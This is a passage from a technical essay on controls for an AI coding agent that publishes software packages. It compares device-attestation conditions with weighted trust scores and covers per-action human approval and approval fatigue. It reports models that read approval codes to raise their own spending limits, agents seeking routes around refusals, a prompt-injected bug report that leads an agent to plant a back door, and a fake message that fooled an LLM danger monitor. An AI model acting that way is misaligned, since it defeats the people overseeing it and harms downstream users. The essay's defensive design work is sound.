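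For this reason, the format includes the separate claims unless the party requesting the assessment explicitly asks the verifier to drop them, and the draft recommends against dropping them. Its sample policy for a relying party checks the verifier's signature, tests whether the status is affirming, and then extracts the claims so that the company can add its own conditions, which are essential for publishing. The draft lists three early-stage software libraries, rating one as alpha and the other two as pre-alpha.

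### What a single ordered level leaves out

Another way to simplify device evidence is to assign each device to one of several ranked levels. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes four assurance levels for the keys that agents use. At AL0, the keys exist only in software. AL1 covers keys in an operating system's key store without hardware isolation, and cloud services that have only a workload identity. AL2 requires dedicated secure hardware, such as a TPM or Apple's Secure Enclave, but doesn't isolate the other software on the machine. AL3 requires a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that holds the keys, isolates the agent's code and measures the software that runs it.

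A verifier assesses the platform's evidence and the relying party receives the level, so the relying party can write a single rule that covers all platforms. Ganesan's example is "publishing requires AL2 and human approval". These are separate conditions, so a device at AL3 still needs human approval. Sharing only the level also helps privacy, because it gives services less information for recognising the same device. Ganesan has not yet built a full implementation or measured the design's performance.

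The levels describe where the keys are and how well the agent's code is isolated. They don't cover patches, disk encryption or management compliance. The developer's laptop could be six months behind on patches, with kernel debugging enabled, and still reach AL2 because its keys are in a TPM. A rule that accepts AL2 or higher would also accept an AL3 cloud machine that the company's management service has never enrolled. The example policy is reasonable for key protection, but it would need further conditions to meet the company's three requirements for publishing.

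Adding patches and encryption to the definition of each level would not fully solve the problem. Suppose the company lets an agent publish only if its laptop has loaded nothing but approved software, and lets it store customer records only if the disk is encrypted. Laptop A has loaded only approved software, but its disk is unencrypted. Laptop B has an encrypted disk but runs a home-made tool that the verifier doesn't recognise. The agent on A should be able to publish but not store records, and the agent on B should be able to store records but not publish.

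No single ladder with one minimum level per action can let laptop A publish but not store records while letting laptop B store records but not publish. If A ranks at least as high as B, any minimum that lets B store records also lets A store them. If B ranks higher, any minimum that lets A publish also lets B publish. A trust score has the same limitation unless the company calculates a different score for each action. With separate conditions, the company checks the result that each action depends on and never has to decide which laptop is better overall.

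### Leaving the decision to the relying party

*xChk* (MacGuire, 2026) applies the same principle to evidence about people. xChk is a login service whose users can prove their identity in several ways, including a government document, a company account and a passkey (a key pair that replaces a password). After a user logs in to another service through xChk, that service receives a signed list of the proofs the user has agreed to share. MacGuire contrasts this list with the numbered assurance levels in government identity standards. With the list, a service can require a particular combination, such as a government document and a passkey, rather than a minimum level.

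The service that receives the list decides whether it is enough, so a bank and a discussion forum could reach different decisions from the same list. The service can send its policy to xChk in advance, and xChk then shows the user whether the proofs they have chosen to share satisfy that policy. xChk doesn't grant or refuse access.

xChk can also compute a trust score from the proofs, their dates and the number of approved actions. The score is advisory, and the standard login token for outside services doesn't include it. MacGuire documents no service that bases access on the score alone. When several agents share a session, xChk gives the session the lowest of their scores, so a highly rated agent can't raise the rating of a poorly rated one.

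The xChk design is an example of how to divide responsibility, but it provides no evidence about device checks. Most of its proofs concern a person's identity, and it does not assess a laptop's boot record. MacGuire documents only one outside service that uses the login in production, and xChk's operator also runs that service. The published measurements cover response times and don't show whether services make better decisions with a list than with a score.

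### The publish policy as conditions

For the coding agent, the company could write the device part of its publish policy in AR4SI's terms:

| Condition | Source | Requirement | If the result is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known company laptop | Signature from the laptop's hardware-bound key | instance-identity is affirming | Refuse |
| Genuine hardware | TPM quote and certificates | hardware is affirming | Refuse |
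| Approved software at boot | TPM quote and boot log | executables is affirming | Refuse |
| Safe settings and current patches | Health report and version data | configuration is affirming | Refuse |
| Management compliance | Flag in the device directory | Flag is true and has not lapsed | Refuse |
| No known bad files | File check, where available | file-system is not contraindicated | Continue |

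The gate allows the upload only if every row passes. For approved software, the company should accept code 3, which covers only the boot process. Code 2 also covers software that loads later, but many laptops don't record enough to support it.

AR4SI has no claim for management compliance. The company could include compliance under the configuration claim, but that claim would then mix signed measurements with reports that malware on the laptop could falsify. A separate condition is clearer. A related IETF draft, Moriarty, Wiseman and colleagues' *Remote Posture Assessment for Systems, Containers, and Applications at Scale* (2026), describes a pattern for attestation results that cover a whole set of configuration benchmarks. This pattern could eventually allow the attested evidence to cover part of compliance.

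The second laptop from the scoring example could publish with a score of 0.785, but this policy can block it. Suppose its late patches leave known vulnerabilities, so the configuration claim is 32, a warning, and its antivirus fault has set the compliance flag to false. The gate then refuses the upload because two conditions fail, and it can report both. AR4SI recommends returning the reasons for a refusal to the device, so the agent could pass them on to the developer.

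Apple and Microsoft return results in their own formats, so the company must map them to the claims before it can use this policy. For example, Apple supplies no boot log, so the company has to decide whether Apple's signed statement about secure boot is enough for the executables condition on a Mac.

The package registry can't check any of these conditions itself. Novak, Richardson and Birkholz (2026) warn in *Trustworthy Enrollment of Secure Credentials* that attestation may be hard to adopt because relying parties must understand attestation results, and many existing services are difficult to change. They propose a credential broker that checks the device and then supplies an ordinary credential that the service accepts. Their June 2026 draft does not yet specify the protocol details. The gate in the example has a similar role, but it keeps the registry credential and performs the upload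 itself, so the agent never holds a credential it could use after the laptop's condition changes.

### Devices that can't meet every condition

The main objection to strict conditions is that they lock out old or only partly supported devices. An Intel Mac can't use Apple's device attestation, even if it is well maintained. A Linux laptop may have a sound TPM but no verifier that has the expected values for its kernel. In both cases, the publish policy refuses the machine even though the missing evidence doesn't show that the machine is unsafe.

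Refusals also accumulate as the company adds conditions. Suppose that on any given day each of the five mandatory conditions fails on 2 per cent of laptops. The gate refuses 2 per cent of the fleet if the same laptops fail all five, and 10 per cent if the failures never overlap. A company should therefore measure its own failures before it adds another condition. A developer could fairly complain if an unrelated antivirus fault blocked the release of an urgent security fix.

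A lower class of action can have fewer conditions. To let the agent read ordinary company code, the company might require only a known laptop and management compliance. It could add the condition on settings and patches for opening a change for review, and require the full list for publishing. AR4SI allows this because its rule applies separately to each context within the relying party. The Intel Mac could then support most of the agent's work, including preparing the release, while a company build server that meets every condition performs the upload.

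A company can also treat a warning differently from a contraindicated result. MacGuire describes AgentBound, a separate framework for governing agents, in which each decision is deny, review or permit and the most cautious judgement takes priority. The publish gate could similarly send a laptop with a minor configuration warning to the security team for review while still refusing one with contraindicated software.

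This reply doesn't help a small company whose only available machine is an old laptop. It may have to replace the laptop or grant an exception. With separate conditions, it can limit the exception to one named laptop, one missing result and a fixed end date. Lowering a score's threshold would also admit every other laptop that reaches the new total, whatever the reason for its low score.

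## The case for tying approval to each action

Suppose the coding agent reads a bug report that contains hidden instructions, follows them, and adds a back door to the library before it asks to publish. The laptop is genuine, its operating system is unmodified, and the management service lists it as compliant. Every condition in the publish policy passes, and the laptop's trust score is 1.00. The gate would have received the same results for a harmless release, because none of the checks depends on what the agent wants to upload.

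Device health is an ongoing property of a machine, but the harm comes from a single upload, so the proof should cover that upload's content, target and time. It should be valid only for uploading a specific archive to a specific package on a specific registry, once and immediately. A person who approves that upload also judges that the release should go out, which no measurement of the laptop can establish.

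The approval has to cover the final action, not an earlier description of it. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent turns a request into a plan, then tool calls, then concrete parameters, and the result may differ materially from the request. If the developer approves "release the bug fix" at ten o'clock and the agent rebuilds the archive at eleven, nobody has approved the archive the agent uploads.

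### A mandate in advance, then approval of one action

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, the design behind the AL0 to AL3 assurance levels, uses two kinds of human signature. One sets limits on the agent in advance, and the other approves a single action.

The design treats the agent as untrusted. A separate program, the runtime, launches the agent and owns its network connections. The authenticator, a background service, runs with different privileges from the agent and controls keys in secure hardware. In the example, the policy gate would be the service the agent has to satisfy.

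At registration, the gate sends a random value. The authenticator creates a key pair used only for that gate and returns an attestation that includes the value. It then shows the developer a plain-language draft of a mandate, a signed statement of what the agent may do with the key. The mandate lists the permitted services and actions, the actions that need fresh approval, the lowest acceptable assurance level and an expiry date. It also states whether the agent may pass work to another agent, which can receive only a narrower mandate.

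The developer signs the mandate with an ordinary passkey. A passkey normally signs a random challenge from a website. Here the mandate's hash takes the place of the challenge, so existing passkeys need no changes.

When the agent later sends a publish request, the runtime takes the gate's address from the live encrypted connection. A browser does the same in a normal passkey login, which is why a fake website can't obtain a signature for the real one. Hostile text may cause the model to contact an attacker's server, but the model can't set the address in the signed data, and the authenticator has no key for that server.

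The authenticator checks the request against the mandate and assembles the action data. This contains the gate's identifier and address, a new random value from the gate, the key's identifier, the mandate's hash, the assurance level, a counter and the action itself. Two flags record whether the action is within the mandate and whether a human approved it. For routine work such as reading code, the authenticator signs based on the mandate alone.

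Publishing is on the list of actions that need step-up approval, a fresh human approval for one specific action. The authenticator sends a summary to the developer's own device, and the developer's passkey signs a hash of the action data:

approval = Sign(passkey, H(action data))

Since the hash covers the random value and the counter, the agent can't reuse the approval for a second upload. The gate checks the signatures, the mandate and the approval, and confirms that the counter has risen since the last request. A counter that hasn't risen suggests that someone has cloned the key, so the gate revokes the key.

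The action data should include the archive's hash. If it names only the package and version, the agent could swap the archive after the developer approves. In Ganesan's design, a service that accepts the request issues a short-lived access token, which the agent might use for another action unless the service restricts it to the approved one. The gate in the example avoids this risk by performing the upload itself.

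The design has not been built, and its security analysis is informal. A formal check of the protocol, including the claim that nobody can replay an approval, is left for future work. The analysis excludes attackers with administrator control of the laptop and people who knowingly approve harmful actions. Judging from incident reports, Ganesan expects per-action approval to block worms that spread by publishing packages, but no one has tested this.

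### Evidence that a person approved

The gate also has to distinguish the developer's approval from one the agent produced. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *I-HITL* (short for "inalienable human-in-the-loop"), assuming that the agent fully controls the laptop. They tested ten models with a digital wallet that emailed approval codes to its owner. With no attacker involved, most of the models sometimes read the code and raised their own spending limit.

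No approval protocol can be secure if the person reaches the service only through the laptop and starts with no secret that the agent lacks. The agent can carry out the same steps the person would and send the results. The service receives the same messages in either case, so it can't tell the agent from the person.

A separate trusted device can solve the problem if its connections to the person and to the service both have some protection. For the first connection, either the device must show the person something the laptop can't read, or the person must give the device an input the laptop can't fake. For the second, the laptop must be unable either to forge messages in one direction or to read them in the other. In practice, the second connection requires attestation, because the service needs evidence that the key was generated by the trusted device and not by the agent.

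A USB security key with a button but no screen fails the first requirement. The button press shows that someone agreed, but that person read the description on the laptop, where malware could display a harmless release while the key signs for a different one. Ganesan's reliance on ordinary passkeys has this weakness. Sending the summary to a separate phone is much safer, but the passkey signature doesn't establish which app displayed the summary or whether it did so accurately.

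Breckenridge and colleagues' prototype, Countersign, uses a phone app as the trusted device. The app displays the action, the developer confirms with a fingerprint or face, and the phone signs. At enrolment, the service checks attestations from Google or Apple. On iPhones these come from App Attest, which is for individual apps. It is separate from Managed Device Attestation, which companies use for Macs.

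| What the gate needs to know | Android | iOS |
|---|---|---|
| The app is genuine | Play Integrity confirms that it matches the copy on Google Play | App Attest confirms that it is the app Apple distributed, on a genuine Apple device |
| The operating system is unmodified | Play Integrity covers the bootloader, system image and recent patches | No evidence; the gate has to assume that nobody has jailbroken the phone |
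| The signing key can't leave the phone | Key attestation shows that secure hardware holds it | App Attest certifies one key, which then vouches for the signing key |
| Every signature needs a fingerprint or face | Secure hardware enforces the rule and attests to it | The attested app vouches for the rule |
| When the evidence dates from | New Play Integrity verdict at each approval, but boot measurements from the last start | Enrolment |

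The fourth row differs because Apple doesn't let apps require Face ID for the key that App Attest certifies. Countersign therefore creates a second Secure Enclave key that does require Face ID, and uses the certified key to sign its public key. The gate then relies on the app's description of the second key, which is reliable only if the phone's operating system hasn't been compromised.

On both systems, the hardware has no record of what was on the screen. Android's secure hardware receives confirmation that a fingerprint matched, but the operating system and the app connect the fingerprint to the message. Google used to offer a stronger version, Android Protected Confirmation, in which a protected part of the phone drew the prompt and signed it together with the message. Google deprecated it because few developers adopted it and it was expensive to maintain.

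The prototype has roughly 800 lines of core code for the service and 150 for each app, so the method looks practical. Common approval apps such as Microsoft Authenticator and Okta Verify already have many of the same parts. According to Breckenridge and colleagues, they fall short partly because the approval covers an identifier chosen by the service rather than the message the person saw. They also usually accept a tap on the touchscreen, which software can imitate.

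Countersign also makes it harder for a developer to let the agent approve its own requests, because the developer can't copy the key out of the phone. iProov, a biometrics company, proposes a live face check for the same purpose. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026) reports the company's argument that a passkey alone doesn't reveal whether a human or an agent authorised an action. The article cites no test of the product. Neither method can show that the developer read the request, and Breckenridge and colleagues explicitly leave careless approval out of their analysis.

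### Joining the action to the state of the device

A gate that collects both approvals and device evidence needs a way to connect them. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* does this by treating authorisation and platform state as two questions with three possible answers each:

| Question | Source of the answer | Good | Bad | Unresolved or out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the action authorised? | Signed action record and policy | Authorised | Unauthorised | Indeterminate |
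| Was the platform sound? | Verifier's check of a hardware quote | Attested | Contested | Expired |

The verdict has two parts, each with three possible values, so there are nine combinations. The paper focuses mainly on "authorised, contested", where the record looks proper but the hardware evidence contradicts the operator's account of the machine. In the example, this would mean the developer approved the release but the laptop had booted an altered kernel. In the opposite case, "unauthorised, attested", a healthy laptop attempts an upload that nobody approved.

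The TPM joins the two answers by signing a quote that includes a digest of the action's outcome and a random value from the verifier. If someone later substitutes a different outcome, it will not match the quote.

The feasibility run tested this on one workstation with a TPM simulated in software. A valid quote with a new random value received the verdict "attested". Changing the measurement that stood in for the AI model changed the verdict to "contested", and replaying an old quote produced "expired". The checker also rejected a forged outcome that arrived with a valid quote.

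All three verdicts used an action record built to be authorised, so the run tested only three of the nine pairs and left out the healthy laptop with an unapproved action. The record was also synthetic, and a simplified checker replaced a full verifier. The run shows that linking the outcome to the quote can work, but it gives no evidence about security on real hardware.

The three platform verdicts also don't cover the case where the verifier can't reach a conclusion about the laptop. Because the quote covers the outcome, the method helps a reviewer after the upload. To prevent a bad upload, a gate would need to request a quote over the proposed action before carrying it out.

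### A grant that works once

In a profile called EBL-Core, Wu and colleagues specify what should happen between a decision to allow an action and the action itself. A proposed action has no effect until the gate issues an execution grant, which permits only that action, and then accepts the grant at the moment of execution.

The agent must first submit a single action with every target and parameter specified. The gate evaluates it under a root policy, which sets fixed limits, and an operational policy, which can add requirements but can't remove any. Every required piece of evidence must be valid, and the gate refuses the action if any is unknown, missing, expired or conflicting, as it would under a rule that checks each condition separately.

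If the answer is yes, the gate records the decision and its inputs, then issues the grant. At execution, it checks again:

execute = (grant is unused) AND (hash of this action = hash in the grant) AND (policy versions are unchanged) AND (evidence and context are unchanged and still satisfy the policy) AND (the time is within the grant's limits)

The final check, the use of the grant and the action must happen as one indivisible step. Otherwise two requests could both pass the check with the same grant, or someone could cancel the grant between the check and the upload. This is harder for a package release than for a change in the gate's own database, because the registry is a separate system and the connection can fail halfway through.

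For software deployment, Wu and colleagues plan tests in which the grant specifies the artifact's exact digest, the release configuration and the destination. So far they have built only a financial-transfer example. It matched the expected result in 34 decision tests and 15 tests of how grants change state. In each of 100 trials, they sent 32 simultaneous requests to use the same grant, and exactly one succeeded. These results cover one small program that keeps its grants in memory, not a production system.

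EBL-Core is broader than Ganesan's design because human approval is only one kind of evidence a policy can require. The company could require the developer's approval as well as every device condition in its publish policy. But the profile compares the evidence at execution with the evidence behind the original decision, and doesn't by itself obtain a new measurement. If the gate collects a new attestation result after issuing the grant, the evidence has changed and the gate must decide again.

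The profile also assumes that every route to the action passes through the gate, which matters because agents look for other routes. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make permission decisions, raises the question of what a refusal means when an agent can reach its goal another way. In the example, the refusal works because only the gate holds the registry credential.

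### Approval fatigue

An approval adds little if the person doesn't read the request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent, who by default had to approve commands and file changes, stopped paying close attention. Security researchers call this approval fatigue. According to Biometric Update, a lead official in NIST's identity work has similarly warned of "consent exhaustion" with agents.

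Anthropic also ran a controlled experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Human review caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, while auto mode, which uses an automatic classifier to decide which commands need to stop, caught 89 per cent. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no project of their own to protect, which may have made them careless, but they knew they were taking part in an evaluation, which could have made them more careful. Anthropic published the figures to justify making its own product the default.

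According to a post by Hyrax, a software vendor, testers in the experiment blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The decline fits approval fatigue. But if the figures are right, testers failed to block roughly five in six dangerous commands even before they had seen many prompts, so fewer prompts alone would not make review reliable.

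Code review offers weaker evidence of the same pattern. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that approval rates for code changes proposed by agents rose by 14.5 percentage points as reviewers gained experience, while their line-by-line comments fell by 22 per cent. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same period. The reviewers may have learned that the agents' work was usually good, though the drop in comments suggests they were also looking less closely. Reviewing code is a different task from answering a permission prompt, and *From Delegation to Action Approval* notes that little is known about whether people who are careful at one are also careful at the other.

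Users who turn on automatic approval can still supervise an agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have moved from checking each step to watching for trouble. Watching is a poor substitute for checking when the agent publishes software, because other people's machines may download a bad release before the developer can interrupt.

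The designs address this mainly by requesting approval less often. Ganesan's mandate limits step-up approval to listed actions, so an agent that makes 300 tool calls in a day, two of them publish requests, would produce two prompts. This works less well when people have many agents. iProov's chief technology officer says that some people already have more than a hundred. If each agent made one release a day, those people would again face more than a hundred prompts. Ganesan acknowledges that only user studies can show whether people review the remaining requests carefully.

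*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares three ways of supervising an AI assistant through 18 actions in a simulated day. One group of participants approves or denies every action, another lets the assistant decide when to ask, and the third sets standing rules first, much as a developer would in a mandate. The tasks involve email, calendars and travel, so the comparison provides only limited evidence about software releases.

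The information in the approval prompt also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. Because the paper examined reports of failures, its figures can't be used to estimate how often prompts work.

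A publish request that displays a package name, a version number and a hash has the same fault. The hash ensures that the gate uploads the approved archive, but the developer can't tell from it whether the archive contains a back door. Since the gate has the archive, it could compare it with the previous release and send the phone a list of changed files and new dependencies. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show how recoverable an action is, so the request could also show whether the company can withdraw the release.

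The gate could run a classifier before it sends the request to the developer. But as the software developer Simon Willison points out, Anthropic's classifier let 11 per cent of the dangerous commands through. If developers assume the classifier has already caught any problem, they may read the remaining requests even less carefully.

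## Whether a strong result can hide a failed one

A developer who approves a release on a phone can't tell whether the laptop's kernel is genuine or its disk encrypted, so the gate still needs a rule for combining the three device results. The example score gives hardware a weight of 0.40, the operating system 0.35 and management compliance 0.25, and the gate allows publishing at 0.75 or more. Suppose a laptop has perfect hardware and operating system results but fails compliance outright:

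S = 0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75

The agent may publish, and the gate would upload the package even if the management service had reported that the disk was unencrypted and the antivirus software was disabled.

### When a single failure can block

Assume for now that each component result is either 1 (pass) or 0 (fail). If component i fails and the others pass, the score is 1 − w_i, where w_i is that component's weight. The gate refuses only if the threshold is higher than this:

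component i can block alone only if threshold > 1 − w_i

In the example, a total hardware failure blocks the action by itself at any threshold above 0.60. The same is true of the operating system above 0.65 and compliance above 0.75. A total failure of any one component therefore blocks the action only if the threshold exceeds 0.75, which is 1 minus the smallest weight. Only a score of 1.00 passes above 0.75, so the score gives the same decisions as requiring all three conditions. At 0.75 or below, at least one of the components can fail completely without blocking the action. At the reading threshold of 0.50, any one of them can.

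Besanson (2026), in *One Gate Is Not Enough*, gives the same condition for weighted sums in general. Besanson's program checks the three-component case exhaustively, but the general proof still needs human review. Besanson claimed in an earlier draft that additive scores can always hide a failure, but a reviewer found a counterexample. The claim fails, for instance, when three results count equally and the total must reach 2.5 out of 3, because a laptop that fails one result can reach only 2.

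The more components a score has, the higher the threshold must be to reject an agent that fails any one of them. With n components the smallest weight is at most 1/n, so the threshold must exceed 0.67 for three components, 0.80 for five and about 0.95 for nineteen. Sharif's agent protocol has five equally weighted components, and its top level starts at 80. An agent with zero for code attestation and full marks elsewhere scores exactly 80 before adjustments, which is enough for the top level, although the protocol's separate deny rules could still stop it.

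*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) compares a score rule with a list of conditions on 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent proposes to write a file. The score rule adds weighted risk signals and refuses the action once the total reaches a limit. With published example weights and their limit, it admitted 56 of the 63 cases it should have blocked and all 24 it should have sent to a reviewer. After tuning in hindsight, it matched the list of conditions in every case. The paper also shows that, for on-or-off signals that can each occur alone, the two rules always agree only if the limit is no higher than the smallest weight, which is the threshold rule above written in terms of risk. Because the cases are artificial, the 56 out of 63 doesn't indicate how often real gates admit actions they should block.

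A weighted score can therefore be safe. But if each component can only pass or fail, setting the weights and threshold so that any single failure blocks the action is the same as requiring every component to pass.

### Graded results and what a weight means

If results can take values between 0 and 1, a threshold just above 0.75 stops only total failures. When the other two results are perfect, the lowest value at which component i still passes is

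lowest passing result = 1 − (1 − threshold) / w_i

| Threshold | Hardware | Operating system | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| 0.875 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

To exclude every laptop with a compliance result below 0.5, a company has to raise the threshold to 0.875. The gate then rejects a laptop with 0.85 on all three components but accepts one with two perfect results and a compliance result of 0.5. It also rejects the laptop from the scoring example, which had results of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.7 and a score of 0.785. That laptop had late patches and an antivirus fault, and the main reason for using a score was to tolerate small faults like these.

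Besanson measured how often a strong result can hide a failed one, using three gates that each give one of five graded responses. Of the 125 possible combinations, 98 include at least one response that should hold the action. Of 264 settings of weights and threshold, the worst admitted 48 of those 98 combinations, though a careful company would avoid that setting.

Decision researchers call a rule compensatory if a good value on one attribute can offset a bad value on another. A weighted sum is compensatory, unlike a list of conditions that must all be met. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to indices that rank countries, points out that people usually choose weights to express importance, but in a weighted sum the weights determine how much of a gain in one attribute offsets a loss in another. In the example, a drop of 0.10 in the hardware result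 lowers the score by 0.04, and a rise of 0.16 in the compliance result offsets this. A security team that gave hardware a weight of 0.40 because it matters most may not have meant to allow that.

In consumer choice, trading one attribute for another reflects a buyer's preferences. Zabolotnii argues that when the attributes are safety conditions, such a trade turns meeting one condition into permission to violate another. Some companies may be willing to let a laptop publish despite an antivirus fault. They can write that exception down so everyone knows which fault they have accepted.

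The handbook also describes a multiplicative alternative, the geometric average, which for the laptop would be

S = h^0.40 × o^0.35 × c^0.25

where h, o and c are the hardware, operating system and compliance results. A zero anywhere now makes the whole score zero. But if hardware and the operating system are perfect, a compliance result of 0.32 is enough to reach 0.75. The OECD recommends this method for people who want some limit on compensation, and considers neither kind of average suitable where one goal must never pay for another.

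### When the other reports depend on the hardware

If the hardware evidence fails and the other two results are perfect, the weighted score is 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60. The agent can't publish, but its score is above the 0.50 threshold, so it can read company code.

The sum treats the two remaining results as if they were as reliable as before. If the TPM quote failed because someone altered the boot files, the altered operating system may be reporting the patch level and antivirus status. Malware that controls the kernel can fake good results for both, so two perfect results may be false for the same reason. Voit and colleagues describe a similar gap in zero-trust systems, where someone with administrator control of a device can manipulate the credentials it uses to gain access. They propose instead a credential that combines the verifier's signed result with fresh evidence signed by the device's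 hardware-based attesting component.

A score can reflect this dependence if the hardware result multiplies everything else:

S = h · (0.40 + 0.35·o + 0.25·c)

The scores are the same as before if the hardware is sound (h = 1), but failed hardware makes the score 0, so the agent can't even read. The laptop that fails only compliance still scores 0.75, so this formula doesn't fix the first problem.

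Compliance reports also depend on the operating system, which suggests going a step further:

S = h · (0.40 + o · (0.35 + 0.25·c))

The formula becomes too harsh here. The laptop with results of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.7 drops from 0.785 to 0.715 and can no longer publish. Its operating system result was 0.6 because patches were late, and a late patch doesn't by itself make the antivirus report false. The multiplier discounts reports from an outdated system as if they were unreliable. It would be better to use a yes-or-no test for whether a source is believable, then grade only what believable sources report.

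A company may want a laptop with an attestation fault to keep reading ordinary code until a restart clears the fault. It can allow this with a separate, looser rule, since two unverified reports that add up to a score of 0.60 are a poor reason to grant access.

Attackers can also influence a score that has only one input. Zabolotnii cites a research deployment in which a language model rated each tool call for danger and the system halted any call rated 3 out of 10 or higher. When testers inserted a fake user message into the text that the model was rating, the average rating of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7, and in 12 of 30 runs it dropped below 3.

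### When a result is missing

When a laptop has no hardware result but is otherwise perfect, its score depends on how the gate treats the missing result. If the gate counts it as zero, the laptop scores 0.60. If the gate drops the hardware term and rescales the remaining weights, the laptop scores 0.60 / 0.60 = 1.00, a perfect score without any evidence that the machine is genuine.

The laptop's score in the scoring example rose in the same way when its compliance report went missing. Leaving out component i, with weight w_i and result x_i, changes the score from S to (S − w_i·x_i) / (1 − w_i). The score therefore rises whenever the missing result is lower than S. Malware can't forge the TPM's signature, but it may well be able to stop the program that sends the quote.

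*Agentic-ZTA* (2026) describes a careful design in which a strong result can still hide a failed one. Several software evaluators judge each access request, and a denial from any core evaluator blocks it. If none denies it, the system averages the scores from the evaluators that responded, weighted by their confidence, and compares the average with a threshold. The system refuses a request for lack of responses only when no core evaluator responds. If an attacker can silence the one evaluator that would have denied the request, the others decide without it. A low score given with low confidence also has little effect on the average. For example, a score of 0.2 with confidence 0.1 and a score of 0.95 with confidence 0.9 produce an average of 0.875.

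The additive method in *Zero Trust Score-based Network-level Access Control in Enterprise Networks* starts from zero and adds points for each attribute it recognises, so an absent attribute adds nothing. Withholding an attribute therefore can't raise the score as long as every value is zero or positive. But the definition also permits negative values, and if a company deducted points for a known fault, leaving that fault unreported would give a higher score than reporting it.

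Counting a missing result as zero is still weaker than blocking the action. If the management service returns nothing for an otherwise perfect laptop, the score is 0.75 and the agent can publish. Zabolotnii's rule blocks the action whenever a mandatory check is unknown. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), which audits recorded test runs of agents, likewise counts a pass it can't re-verify as a failure. A publish gate should also block when a mandatory result is missing, but log "missing" separately from "bad", since a missing result may need a restart and a bad one an investigation.

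### Small changes in weights, and facts counted twice

The choice of weights can reverse a decision, as it did for the laptop that scored 0.785, and can determine whether a device passes despite completely failing one check. With weights of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, the laptop that fails compliance would score 0.70 instead of 0.75, and the gate would refuse it.

The OECD considers weights value judgements, whatever method produces them, and recommends recalculating an index under other plausible choices. A gate could do this for each request. The score of the laptop that fails compliance drops from 0.80 to 0.70 as the compliance weight rises from 0.20 to 0.30, so its result depends on which weights the company picks. The gate could decide on its own when all plausible weights give the same result, and send the other cases to the security team.

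Security has long used this kind of score. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Householder and colleagues, 2021) objects that the CVSS standards group has not justified the formula formally or empirically, and that analysts interpret its inputs inconsistently. The designers intended scores to be accurate to within half a point, and "high" becomes "critical" at 9.0. The paper calculates that a score of 8.9 is really 60 per cent high and 40 per cent critical.

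The same thing happens to a laptop that scores near the 0.75 threshold. If one administrator rates its late patches at 0.6 and another at 0.5, its score differs by 0.035, the same margin by which the laptop that scored 0.785 passed. Spring and colleagues prefer decision trees with named categories, though they describe their own trees as hypotheses that need testing. Categories also have cutoffs, so a patch that is 29 days late may be classed differently from one that is 31 days late. But when each condition is checked separately, an error about patches affects only the patch condition and can't offset a fault in something else.

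Counting the same thing under two indicators gives it more weight than anyone intended. The OECD explains that its real weight is the sum of the two indicators' weights. Suppose patch level makes up half of the operating system result and half of the compliance result. Its real weight is then 0.175 + 0.125 = 0.30, more than the 0.25 given to compliance as a whole. A laptop that fails only the patch check scores 0.70 and can't publish. If the company counted patches only under the operating system, the same laptop would score 0.825 and could publish.

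*Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (2026) groups penalties that have a common cause, so that one misconfiguration can't drive a tool's trust score to zero. Finding the groups takes judgement. The OECD gives the example of the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website. The two have a correlation of 0.88 but may still describe different things, so correlation alone is a poor reason to reduce a measure's weight.

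Two reports of the same fact can be useful when they disagree, such as when a software report shows BitLocker off after the boot measurement showed it on. Averaging them reduces that warning to a middling score. If each report were a separate condition, the gate would require both to be good, and a second report that agreed with the first would not change the result.

### Why 0.75 is not a 75 per cent probability

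The formula gives no reason to treat a score between 0 and 1 as a probability. If 0.75 meant a 75 per cent chance that a laptop was sound, about three quarters of the laptops with that score would turn out to be sound. To use scores this way, the company would have to calibrate them by comparing past scores with what investigators later found and converting each score into the observed rate of sound laptops.

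Calibrating the score requires many known outcomes. If one laptop in a thousand is compromised, a company with 2,000 laptops has about two cases, too few to estimate a rate of compromise for each range of scores. Most laptops at 0.75 may be sound, so the score could greatly overstate the danger. It could also understate the danger for a particular group. A laptop with 0.75 on every component and one that fails compliance outright have the same score, and a calibrated rate would average the two.

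A weighted sum of probabilities is not itself a probability. Zabolotnii describes a vendor's introductory example that adds three weighted probabilities and quarantines a message when the sum reaches 0.6. A message that is 85 per cent likely to be a request for credentials scores only 0.38 if the other two signals are absent, so it is neither quarantined nor sent for human review. Elsewhere, the vendor's documentation gives each hazard its own threshold, so the vendor evidently knows about the problem.

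Spring and colleagues cite research in which high CVSS scores did not predict which flaws attackers would commonly exploit. CVSS is designed to measure severity rather than likelihood, so this is partly a criticism of how people use it. People would be tempted to misuse a device score in the same way, by treating it as a prediction.

### Veto conditions first, then a score

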